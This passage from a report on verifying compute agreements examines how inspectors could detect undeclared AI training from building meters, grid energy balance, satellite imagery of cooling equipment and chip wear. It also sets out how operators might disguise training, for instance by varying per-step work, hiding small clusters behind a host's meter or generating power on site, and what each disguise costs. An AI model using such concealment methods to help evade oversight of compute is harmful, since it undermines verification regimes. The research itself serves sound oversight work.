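The variety of honest work may be a bigger obstacle than scale. Kimpson's operator declared one model running under steady conditions, whereas a commercial service runs many models, with long and short prompts and demand that changes by the minute. Wang and colleagues found that the energy per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. A declaration of only "serving this model" would therefore cover very different patterns of power. The verifier would have to add all of them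 to the reference, and each addition might make some disguised training look normal. Kimpson did not test how quickly that would happen.

Even in the simple case, the margin was narrow. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale, and hidden training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest-scoring window of hidden training was only 0.017 above the highest threshold that different recordings might plausibly have produced. Kimpson's disguises were fixed in advance and did not include the diluted, partial training on which both classifiers had performed worst. Nobody has yet published a test in which an operator studies the signature check and adapts its disguise accordingly, the kind of test that reduced Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 43%.

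## What can be seen from the building's meter, the power grid and the air

The experiments in the previous section all needed access to individual chips, through either their telemetry or a probe on a power cable. Inspectors could fit a meter where electricity enters the building without opening a rack or seeing any code, and it would cover every chip inside. Outside the building, electricity companies already meter their customers, and anyone can buy satellite images.

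Measurements taken farther from the chips show less detail. The building's meter adds together the power used by cooling and by all the jobs running inside, and the equipment between the chips and the meter smooths out fast changes. But the power swings of a large training run become easier to see, because its chips work in step. If each of N chips varies its power by the same amount, the total varies by N times that amount when they vary together, but only by about √N times when they vary independently. With 10,000 chips, the total varies about 100 times as much when they vary together.

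### Following the rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results, usually about once a second. Power falls by around 30% during the exchange. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector to find this rhythm in a data centre's total power.

The rhythm drifts because every training step waits for the slowest chip. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where signals also drift.

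The detector takes five minutes of readings and divides them into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. In every piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency for each piece so as to make this score as high as possible:

V = (ΣL − Σd) ÷ 36

L is the natural logarithm of the strength at the chosen frequency, relative to the median strength in that piece. d is the number of steps between the frequencies chosen for one piece and the next. Each step is 0.0625 cycles a second and lowers the score by one point, as much as a 2.7-fold loss of signal strength in a single piece would. A drifting rhythm still scores well because the chosen frequencies can follow it without losing many points. Random fluctuations score badly because their strongest frequency jumps around from piece to piece.

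Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a working data centre, so all their detection rates come from simulated power data. In the simulations, one large job, either training or inference, used 90% of the computing power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the five-minute windows in which the large job was inference. The detector then identified every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

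The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With readings averaged over a full second, it fell to 32%, because each average then covers about one whole cycle and cancels it out.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would mean about three false alarms a day at every building. A verifier can do better by combining windows, and has plenty of time to do so, since large training runs last for weeks or months. Kimpson and colleagues first give each window a value p, the share of honest windows that score at least as high. They convert this into a weight of evidence,

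e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the weights as the day goes on. A window that only 1% of honest windows would match has a weight of 5, while a middling one has a weight of about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000, which five windows with a weight of 5 would achieve. Honest windows have an average weight of 1, so if they are independent of one another, an honest building has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

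To test the detector against cheating, they simulated eight kinds of concealment in 46 versions of differing strength. They assumed that the operator knew the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. The detector caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 versions, whereas the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested had done badly under similar conditions. Adding irregular pauses between training steps hid at most 24% of windows and made the training take about 2.6 times as long.

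Only one kind of concealment worked well: greatly varying how much work the chips did in each step, which did not slow them down. One version hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%. Over a full day, the detector caught every run that used the first version. For the second, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

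This concealment makes the model learn less from the same amount of computing. Kimpson and colleagues measured the loss on a real chip by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. With the version that hid more, the model ended up no better than one trained normally on about 207 million tokens, so the operator needed 93% more computing for the same result. Adjusting the training settings reduced that to 81%. The version that hid less needed 267% more. These figures come from a tiny model and a short search, so a more efficient schedule may exist. Even so, a company that has to nearly double the computing for its largest training run, and still faces an 87% chance of exposure in the first day, has little reason to try.

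It is uncertain how much of this would hold in a real building. The simulated training follows a model that Ko and Zhu built to study power grid stability. The model draws on published measurements, but they could not test it in detail because companies keep facility-level recordings private. Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves, and nobody has compared it with real recordings. They also did not model equipment that stores energy to even out a building's power draw.

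Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, an article from the US Department of Energy, reports that synchronised training makes the load on the grid oscillate, sometimes at frequencies that could interfere with nearby power plants. Many grids already have instruments that detect the slower oscillations well but miss or distort fast ones.

The rhythm may sometimes fall outside the detector's range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used logs from three real training jobs on 8 or 16 chips. Their cycles lasted 10 to 16 seconds, which puts them well below that range. Larger jobs may be faster. Parshall cites one big run whose oscillations were mostly between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but would need longer recordings.

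Alarms are also harder to interpret when several jobs share a meter. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run to as little as a fifth of the computing load and still detected every run. But smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest of the load, and the rhythms of their power use may have caused some of the alarms. If an agreement allows such jobs, inspectors could not tell from an alarm whether a permitted job had caused it.

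A rhythm can also come from sources other than training. Kimpson and colleagues tested more elaborate versions of the detector on several other loads with a similar cycle, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and the detectors misclassified at least 97% of those recordings as training. The power controls on some chips also produce a slow oscillation. Researchers who search for gravitational waves keep lists of known interference from their instruments, and a verifier could keep a similar list for each building.

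### Searching the grid for undeclared sites

Parshall mainly asks whether the electricity grid can reveal computing at undeclared sites. The concern is a training run spread over many small sites, or "islands". Each island trains its own complete copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only periodically, so the sites do not need fast connections.

The smallest island Parshall considers has 16 Nvidia H100s, the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kW, or about as much as 20 average American households use at 1.2 kW each. The island would also need something like a second air-conditioning unit running all year, so Parshall thinks an ordinary home is a very unlikely hiding place.

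Newer chips reduce the figure somewhat. Parshall estimates that two of Nvidia's small liquid-cooled servers, with slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, would draw about 15 kW.

Among businesses, two simple measurements narrow the search. One is the average load. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. The other is the load factor:

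load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Chips that train day and night have a load factor close to 1, while a business that closes at night typically has one of around 0.5. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 490,000 such buildings in the country, about 3,700 ordinary buildings would look like an island, few enough to inspect. However, the sample was mostly university and public buildings, and a 26 kW island would be among buildings smaller than those sampled. An operator could lower the load factor by running the chips half the time, but would then need twice as many chips or twice as long to do the same training.

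About 85% of American commercial meters can already collect readings every hour or every 15 minutes. These readings are enough to calculate both figures, but they are far too infrequent to show the rhythm of training.

An island that bypasses its meter requires a different method, known as energy balance. The utility measures the power entering part of its network and subtracts everything that the customers' meters record:

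unexplained load = power supplied − sum of customers' readings − losses in the wires

Parshall tried this on recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus, where a substation meter carried about 1 MW. What remained after the subtraction fluctuated by 4 or 5 kW, so the 26 kW jump when an island switched on would stand out clearly. But ordinary equipment still caused an unexplained jump of 19 to 24 kW about once a day. The method also works better for changes than for steady loads, because Parshall had to fit a constant to allow for losses, and that constant would have included the load of any island already running.

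The test covered one well-instrumented campus, and nobody has yet repeated it on a utility's network, where a single line may serve over a thousand customers. The analysis also comes from the paper's appendices, which Parshall says an AI model wrote.

Parshall also looked for the training cycle itself, by adding the logged jobs to real recordings from campus networks. Electricity reaches most businesses on three separate wires, and the result depended on how the chips were connected to them. A 16-chip island connected to only one wire unbalanced the three, and its cycle was detectable in almost every hour. Spreading the load evenly across all three usually hid the cycle among the other loads. Even the version that worked had a target of about one false alarm a day on each line, which would mean six million a month across the around 200,000 such lines in the United States.

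### Lessons from electricity theft

Utilities have searched for hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.6% of what the main utility, BC Hydro, sold. Parshall uses police records of lamps to estimate that lighting alone drew 20 to 32 kW per site. At that rate, the stolen electricity would have supplied 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Counting fans and cooling would raise the power per site and reduce the number of sites to perhaps 1,200 to 1,700. In either case, a typical site used at least about as much power as a 16-chip island.

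BC Hydro installed smart meters and eventually compared customers' readings with those from about 9,000 points on its network. It reports that theft fell by more than 80%. This is encouraging but weak evidence for energy balance in particular, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro did not start balancing whole lines until about 2015. The smart meters themselves probably caused most of the drop.

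Smaller loads have also attracted attention. Court filings indicate that Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers who used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of only 3.8 kW. But electricity theft is often discovered without data analysis. At five British electricity suppliers in 2013, data analysis produced 8% of the leads, while nearly half came from people who read or maintained meters and about a quarter from tip-offs, the police and other sources. This supports Baker and colleagues' case for combining sensors with interviews and whistleblower programmes.

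The comparison with theft has a limit, as Parshall acknowledges. Most of these customers were stealing electricity or paying a household rate for commercial use, so the utility was losing money and had its own reason to investigate. An island that pays its bills on a business meter leaves no gap in the energy balance and costs the utility nothing, so somebody would have to require the utility to look for it.

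### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A careful operator might put the island inside a factory or hospital, behind the host's meter. Parshall assumes that the host would need to use at least five times as much power as the island, because the island would obviously raise a smaller host's power use. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. Inspectors could not tell from meter readings which sites had them, so they would have to visit sites at random.

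The number of visits depends on how many islands there are to find. If S islands are hidden among N possible hosts, and a visit to the right host finds the island with probability d, the number of visits needed for a chance g of finding at least one is

k = N · [1 − (1 − g)<sup>1/S</sup>] ÷ d

Parshall gives the inspectors two years and sets g at 95%:

| Operations in the hidden run | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year if every visit succeeds | Inspections a year if half of them fail |
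|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. On these figures, looking for a run at the old American reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations seems quite practical. A run that size would also be risky for the operator because over a hundred hosts, electricians and technicians might notice something odd.

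The smaller run, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is harder to detect. At this threshold, which Anthropic now recommends, inspectors would have only 13 islands to find and would need to visit a fifth of all possible hosts.

The table also relies on some optimistic assumptions. One is that inspectors know how large the islands are. If they don't, the figure for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations rises from 2,649 to 6,748. Another is that the utility notices every island in a host less than five times the island's size. Parshall tested the simplest possible check, which flags a lasting 20% rise in monthly electricity use, and it missed 17% to 26% of these islands. Those misses would roughly double the number of random visits. If half the visits also failed, the total would be about four times the figure in the table, or some 10,000 visits a year for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and nearly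 100,000 for one of 10<sup>25</sup>.

Whether 95% is a sensible target depends on what the operator stands to gain. By Parshall's reasoning, a rational operator will cheat only if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of discovery deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty. That would stop most companies, but it might not deter a government that believed a secret model would decide a war.

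### What a large load leaves unsaid

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are much less hopeful about finding hidden sites from their electricity use. In their example, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night. A utility would certainly see this load but would not know what it was for. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and that is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can also draw similar loads around the clock. At known data centres, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, the utility can follow a site's total load but not how it is split between computing and cooling.

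Small sites are probably easier to narrow down than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, provided that each has its own meter. They expect the task to get harder as sites get smaller, and write that a 100 kW site would be one of millions of medium-sized American businesses with refrigeration, telephone equipment or other machinery that never stops. But Parshall, using the same government survey of commercial buildings, counted fewer than a million that average 25 kW or more, and few large buildings have such a flat load.

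The two papers also assume different opponents. Parshall limits the conclusions to a country searching its own territory with meters it trusts, and sets aside operators that generate their own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider international agreements, in which a government might control the utility and could refuse to share its records. They point out that an operator of any size could avoid the grid by generating power on site. Grid records might therefore work well for a national regulator but be almost useless against a hostile state.

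Disrupting an electrical load can help show what it is for. Parshall describes how engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, cut off the internet in two villages without warning. Electricity use immediately fell by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 cryptocurrency mining machines. Cutting off the internet might not work on an island that trains for long periods without exchanging data with the others.

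### Estimating capacity from above

Satellites avoid the need for a utility's cooperation. A large data centre needs bulky equipment outside the building to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses this equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do. Rows of fans distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, as do backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and calculate

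computing power supply = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. The type of chip is often a guess based on what the owner was buying at the time.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit for the site. Results elsewhere are less precise. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site with an estimated 100 MW for computing, that could mean anywhere from about 49,000 to 96,000 H100s. Such estimates are useful for ranking the world's data centres,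 but they are too imprecise to reveal a hidden job that uses a tenth of one data centre's capacity.

Misidentifying the cooling system can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

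The main weakness of satellite imagery is that it can miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit at around 10 MW. Above that size, cooling towers look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres or so. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW the whole site fits in a shipping container. A classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. These limits assume that nobody has tried to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could work even at around 100 MW, though it would be difficult.

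Coverage is incomplete for larger sites too. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The group concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, so the missing sites are not necessarily secret.

Images are especially useful for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' announcements. The public statements did not always match what the images showed, and the report concludes that nobody should rely on announcements, official timelines or permits alone.

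The Memphis site, called Colossus, is also the best-known case in which aerial pictures showed something missing from a company's paperwork. Before the site had its full grid connection, xAI ran 20 gas turbines there without permits, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The public found out only because civil society organisations paid for flights over the site. The group's account is second-hand and hard to follow in places, since it also says that these unpermitted turbines ran at double their permitted capacity, so its figures should be treated with caution. The case shows why a utility's records are not enough. Electricity that a company generates on its own land never passes through the grid's meters, though the turbines are visible from the air.

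Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a data centre has started operating, which ordinary pictures of a finished building may not show. But a hot cooling unit looks the same whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Even when Epoch AI knows a building's capacity well, it sometimes cannot say which company is using the chips or how many it is using, because cloud providers and AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

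## What the ageing of chips reveals about their past use

A chip, unlike a meter or a satellite image, keeps traces of work that nobody was monitoring at the time. Use makes its transistors switch slightly more slowly and brings its insulation, wiring and solder closer to failure. An outsider might hope to estimate from these changes how many hours the chip has run, and check that against the operator's log.

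No tests on AI chips have been published, so the evidence comes from engineering models of chip lifetime, experiments on small processors, and failure records from large computing centres. These sources suggest that wear can often show whether a chip has been used, and sometimes roughly for how long. Wear reveals very little about what the chip computed.

### How transistors slow down

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold voltage. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the path that carries the current. Two ageing processes leave charge and defects in or beside this layer, which raises the threshold voltage and makes the transistor slower to switch.

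Bias temperature instability (BTI) acts while the transistor is on. Researchers still debate the mechanism. In the most common explanation, according to Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems*, voltage and heat break weak bonds between silicon and hydrogen, and positive charge then spreads into the insulation. The threshold rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A common formula is

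ΔV<sub>th</sub> = A · V<sup>α</sup> · e<sup>−E/kT</sup> · t<sup>n</sup>

ΔV<sub>th</sub> is the rise in threshold voltage, V is the supply voltage, T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time under stress. A is a constant that depends on the manufacturing process. The exponents α and n come from tests, and n is usually about 1/4. The Arrhenius factor, e<sup>−E/kT</sup>, describes many processes that speed up with heat. E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly temperature affects the rise in threshold voltage, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10<sup>−5</sup> electronvolts (eV) per kelvin.

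When the voltage is removed, some of the charge returns and the threshold falls again. Lanzieri and colleagues cite evidence that this recovery can be complete, but also studies that found part of the damage is permanent. Either way, continuous use does much more damage than use with breaks. Two chips with the same total hours of use can therefore show different amounts of BTI, and a chip that has just stopped running will look more worn than it will after a month unused.

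Hot-carrier damage happens while a transistor is switching. Some of the charge carriers moving through it gain enough energy to enter the insulation or damage its boundary. This damage does not recover. Lanzieri and colleagues describe it as directly proportional to how often the transistor switches, while Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*, describe a weaker dependence. In its simplest form, theirs amounts to

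ΔV<sub>th</sub> = B · (a · f · t)<sup>m</sup>

where f is the clock frequency, a is the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches, t is the time in use, m is less than 1, and B covers the effects of voltage, temperature and design.

The product a · f · t is the number of times the transistor has switched, so hot-carrier damage is the closest thing a chip has to a built-in counter of its work. But it tracks switching rather than operations, and the power measurements on the A100 showed that the amount of switching per operation depends on the number format and even on the data. A chip that multiplied mostly zeros would show less hot-carrier damage than one that did the same number of multiplications on random numbers.

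### Failures of insulation, wiring and solder

The insulating layer can also break down completely, which engineers call time-dependent dielectric breakdown. Under a strong electric field, defects build up in the layer, with no visible effect at first. Eventually enough of them overlap to form a path for current, and the transistor leaks and slows down. The leaking current heats the path, which creates more defects and more current until the transistor is destroyed.

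In the chip's wiring, the main problem is electromigration. Electrons moving through a very thin wire push metal atoms along with them. Atoms gradually disappear from one part of the wire and pile up in another, until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour. The standard model is Black's equation:

MTF = C · J<sup>−2</sup> · e<sup>φ/kT</sup>

MTF is the median time to failure in hours, by which half of a large group of identical wires would have failed. J is the current density, or current per unit of cross-sectional area, φ is the activation energy for the movement of atoms, and C is a constant. Black's original exponent was 2, but later experiments have found values from about 1 to 3. Doubling the current density might therefore cut a wire's life to anywhere from a half to an eighth.

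Heat shortens this life considerably. For two temperatures T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, with T<sub>2</sub> the higher, the Arrhenius factor implies that ageing is faster at T<sub>2</sub> by

acceleration = e<sup>(φ/k) · (1/T<sub>1</sub> − 1/T<sub>2</sub>)</sup>

If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, an illustrative value, a wire at 60°C ages about 4.7 times as fast as one at 40°C.

Solder joints suffer mainly from changes in temperature. The chip, the solder and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so each cycle of heating and cooling bends the joints slightly. The Coffin-Manson model puts the number of cycles to failure at

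N = D · (ΔT)<sup>−q</sup>

where ΔT is the difference between the highest and lowest temperature in each cycle, and D and q are constants that engineers fit to tests. Indium Corporation, a solder manufacturer, notes that much of the work behind the model used solder made of tin and lead, and that there is less experience with lead-free solder.

Solder fatigue is poor evidence of how much computing a chip has done. A chip that trains one model for a month may stay hot throughout and go through few large temperature cycles. A chip that serves customers by day and idles at night would go through about 30 in the same month. The second chip might have done half as much computing and still have more heavily worn solder joints.

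### Why the models are hard to run backwards

Engineers use these models to estimate how long a product will last across large numbers of chips. They test samples at high temperature, voltage or current so that failures come quickly, then calculate what would happen in normal use. For electromigration, they usually assume that individual lifetimes follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), as *Test Data Analysis and Lifetime Extrapolation* explains, so the result is a median lifetime and a spread.

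The spread in failure times matters a great deal to someone examining a single chip, but little to a manufacturer estimating how many chips will fail under warranty. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of failure time were 0.5, the middle 95% of wires with identical histories would fail at between about 0.4 and 2.7 times the median time. Most chips have not failed, and their survival gives even less information. In an example from Indium Corporation, 100 samples go through the same 560 heating cycles. Three fail, after 491, 511 and 539 cycles, and the other 97 survive.

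Gradual slowing is more promising, because an investigator can measure it on a chip that still works. Solving the BTI formula for time gives

t = [ΔV<sub>th</sub> ÷ (A · V<sup>α</sup> · e<sup>−E/kT</sup>)]<sup>1/n</sup>

With n = 1/4, the investigator must raise the measured shift to the fourth power, which greatly enlarges any error in the measurement. This table shows the effect for a chip that actually ran for 10,000 hours, assuming everything else in the formula is known exactly.

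| Error in the measured shift | Inferred hours |
|---|---|
| 5% either way | 8,145 to 12,155 |
| 10% either way | 6,561 to 14,641 |
| 20% either way | 4,096 to 20,736 |

The shift is also small compared with the differences between new chips. Vakil and colleagues report that designers typically allow for a slowdown of 5–10% over an average of five to seven years. If a chip has slowed by 5% in five years, a 1% error in the investigator's estimate of its original speed produces a 20% error in the estimated slowdown. Assuming the slowdown is proportional to the shift in threshold voltage, the inferred age could then be anywhere from 2 to 10 years. Supposedly identical GPUs in large computing centres differed in performance by 8% on average, which is more than the 5% slowdown in this example. Inferring a single chip's age this way seems hopeless without a trustworthy measurement from when it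 was new.

Estimating past use from the shift also becomes harder as the chip gets older. According to the formula, a chip accumulates half of its five-year shift in the first four months. The fifth year adds only about 5% of the total, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point of speed in the same example.

Voltage causes an even larger error than time does. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, used this kind of formula to age small processors quickly, with α = 3.5 and n = 0.25. Measured in hours, the rate of ageing then rises with the 3.5 ÷ 0.25 = 14th power of voltage, so raising the voltage by 5% almost doubles the rate. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that an A100's voltage can vary by about 10% either way. If the exponent of 14 applied to that chip, it would age 17 times as fast at the top of this range as at the bottom. Williams and colleagues' values describe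 a much simpler processor with a supply of 3.3 V, so 17 is not a reliable estimate for the A100. But any similar exponent would make a chip's hours of use very hard to infer without a record of its voltage.

Averaging measurements from thousands of chips would largely cancel out the errors caused by differences between individual chips, and a verifier interested in a whole site does not need to know each chip's history. Averaging would not remove errors that all the chips share. If the verifier's voltage figure were 2% too low for every chip, the exponent of 14 would make the total hours appear about a third higher than they were, however many chips the site had.

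### What a temperature record adds

A record of a chip's temperature would remove one of the unknowns. The investigator could divide the record into short periods, work out the Arrhenius factor for each, and add up the equivalent hours at some standard temperature:

equivalent hours = Σ (acceleration at that temperature × hours at that temperature)

A chip's average temperature is not enough to estimate its ageing, because ageing speeds up more in hot periods than it slows in cool ones. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that spent 4,000 hours at 40°C and 4,000 at 60°C has aged as much as one that spent about 23,000 hours at 40°C. Using the average of 50°C for all 8,000 hours would give the equivalent of only about 18,000 hours at 40°C. For solder, the temperature record would also show the number and size of the heating cycles the joints had been through.

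How much this helps depends on the ageing process. In Williams and colleagues' BTI formula, the activation energy is only 0.02 eV. Converting threshold shift to hours multiplies that by four, but a chip at 60°C still ages only 20% faster than one at 40°C. Temperature affects electromigration much more, at least with the illustrative activation energy of 0.7 eV, but electromigration is much less useful for working out the history of a chip that still runs.

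Temperature is also an indirect measure of how hard a chip worked, because it depends partly on the cooling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared three American supercomputers with similar liquid cooling. Their GPUs averaged 29°C on Perlmutter, 36°C on Delta and 38°C on Polaris. On Polaris, pairs of GPUs share a cooling loop, and the second GPU the liquid reached was 3 to 5°C warmer than the first. A verifier would be wrong to treat these differences as differences in work.

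Comparing neighbouring chips avoids part of this problem. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, studied failures in a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They compared each GPU with up to seven others doing the same task in the same machine, so that a change in the work would not look like a fault in one chip. But they had only one reading a minute, and some counters were missing for days. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) adds that software readings are too infrequent to capture load changes that take less than a millisecond, so they don't show how each phase of the work stresses the chip.

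A larger problem is that the operator normally keeps the temperature record and could falsify it like any other telemetry. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 10,000 hours at 40°C cause as much ageing as about 2,100 hours at 60°C, so a false temperature record could make heavy use look like light use at a higher temperature. The investigator would be relying on one of the operator's records to check another.

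The verifier's own temperature probe would solve this from the day it was installed, but from then on the verifier could also use a power meter, which measures the chip's activity much more directly. For earlier years, only the operator could have recorded the temperature. Old maintenance logs might still be useful if the operator had no reason to falsify them at the time and has had no opportunity since.

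### Telling used chips from new ones

Most experiments on the ageing of chips had a simpler aim, which was to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. One approach is to build a sensor into the chip. The usual sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that each turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Because the number is odd, the loop never settles, and its signal flips back and forth at a frequency

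f = 1 ÷ (2 · N · d)

where N is the number of inverters and d is the delay of each one. As the transistors age, d increases and the frequency falls.

One design that Vakil and colleagues describe puts two ring oscillators on the same chip, one that is always on and one that rarely runs. Their frequencies should be close when the chip is new, but the always-on oscillator should slow down more with use. They consider this design inaccurate because small manufacturing differences can also make the frequencies differ. Another design replaces the rarely used oscillator with a stored record of the always-on oscillator's original frequency, protected by a digital signature. Williams and colleagues are more positive about ring oscillators in general and report that systems based on them can detect a month of moderate use with over 99% accuracy.

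Even if they worked perfectly, these sensors would give a verifier only part of the information it needs. An always-on oscillator records how long the chip had power, so a chip that sat idle for a year with its power on would look as old as one that trained models all year. In 2020, Williams and colleagues knew of no system on the market with ageing sensors. Manufacturers could add them to future chips, but not to the chips already in data centres.

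Vakil and colleagues propose comparing circuits already in the chip's design. Some paths through a chip age more than others because their transistors switch more often or stay on longer. The method uses the chip's design files to predict which paths will age most and which least, then measures the delays of both groups. The difference between measured and expected delays should be about the same for both groups on a new chip, but diverges between them as the chip is used. The method needs no unused chip for comparison, but it does need the design files, which normally only the designer has.

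*Silicon Dating*, by Williams and colleagues, uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside almost every processor, and needs neither a sensor nor the design files. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters that hold each other in one of two states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the transistor with the lower threshold voltage usually switches on first and sets the cell's value. Small manufacturing differences make most cells start with the same value every time. In a new memory, about half of the cells start as 0 and half as 1.

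Use upsets this balance. While a cell stores a 0, BTI wears the transistors on one side, which makes the cell more likely to start as a 1 in future. Storing a 1 has the opposite effect. Programs tend to store more 0s than 1s. In the five programs that Williams and colleagues tested, the average bit was a 1 for 23% of the time. A used memory should therefore start with more 1s than a new memory.

The experiment used Texas Instruments microcontrollers, which are small, simple processors, each with 512 bytes of SRAM. Williams and colleagues ran one of the five programs on each of five chips at 80°C and 4.75 V, well above the normal 3.3 V. By their formula, an hour under these conditions equalled 280 hours of normal use, so 156 hours represented about five years. They compared the chips' start-up values with those of 18 new chips.

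| What the method used | Accuracy after 4.6 months of simulated use | Accuracy after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up values and known patterns in this type of memory | 72.9% | 84.1% |
| The same, and knowledge of the program that had run | 82.8% | 92.0% |

Williams and colleagues calculated these percentages on 2,000 simulated chips, half new and half used, so guessing would have been right half the time. They generated the simulated chips from the variation among their real ones. The percentages therefore depend on only five aged chips and on the assumption that ageing at high voltage and temperature leaves the same traces as years of normal use.

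Williams and colleagues then left the aged chips without power for six weeks. BTI partly recovered, and accuracy fell by about 7%. Differences among new chips reduced accuracy more. When the team chose a group of new chips with about twice as much variation, accuracy without knowledge of the program fell from 84.1% to 68.4%.

### Estimating how long a chip has run

A verifier who already knows that the chips have been used needs to estimate for how many hours. Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) came closest to this in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*. They studied 154 circuit boards in a public testbed in France, where outside users book boards to run experiments. The boards had aged through two to 18 months of real use rather than artificially in an oven.

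Each board had 64 kilobytes of SRAM. The researchers started each memory 1,000 times and calculated 56 statistics from the values that appeared, such as the percentage of ones and how it changed from one end of the memory to the other. They trained several machine-learning models on 107 boards and tested them on the other 47.

No single statistic was very informative. The best had a correlation of 0.54 with hours of use, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Combining all 56 statistics gave better estimates. The best model explained 77% of the variation in use among the test boards, and its estimates were off by 24% on average, or about three months for a board with a year of use.

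The researchers also used the models to sort each board into a time range. With six-month ranges, the best models had an F1 score of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. With nine-month ranges, the score rose to 0.94, but there were then only two possible ranges, less than nine months and more than nine months.

An average error of 24% is good for a method that needs no sensor and no measurement from when the boards were new. But a verifier using it would miss hidden work equal to a tenth of a site's computing unless the errors cancelled out across many chips, and nobody has tested whether they would. The researchers also trained the models on boards whose use they already knew, and tested them on boards from the same testbed. A verifier would need a similar collection of AI chips with trustworthy histories.

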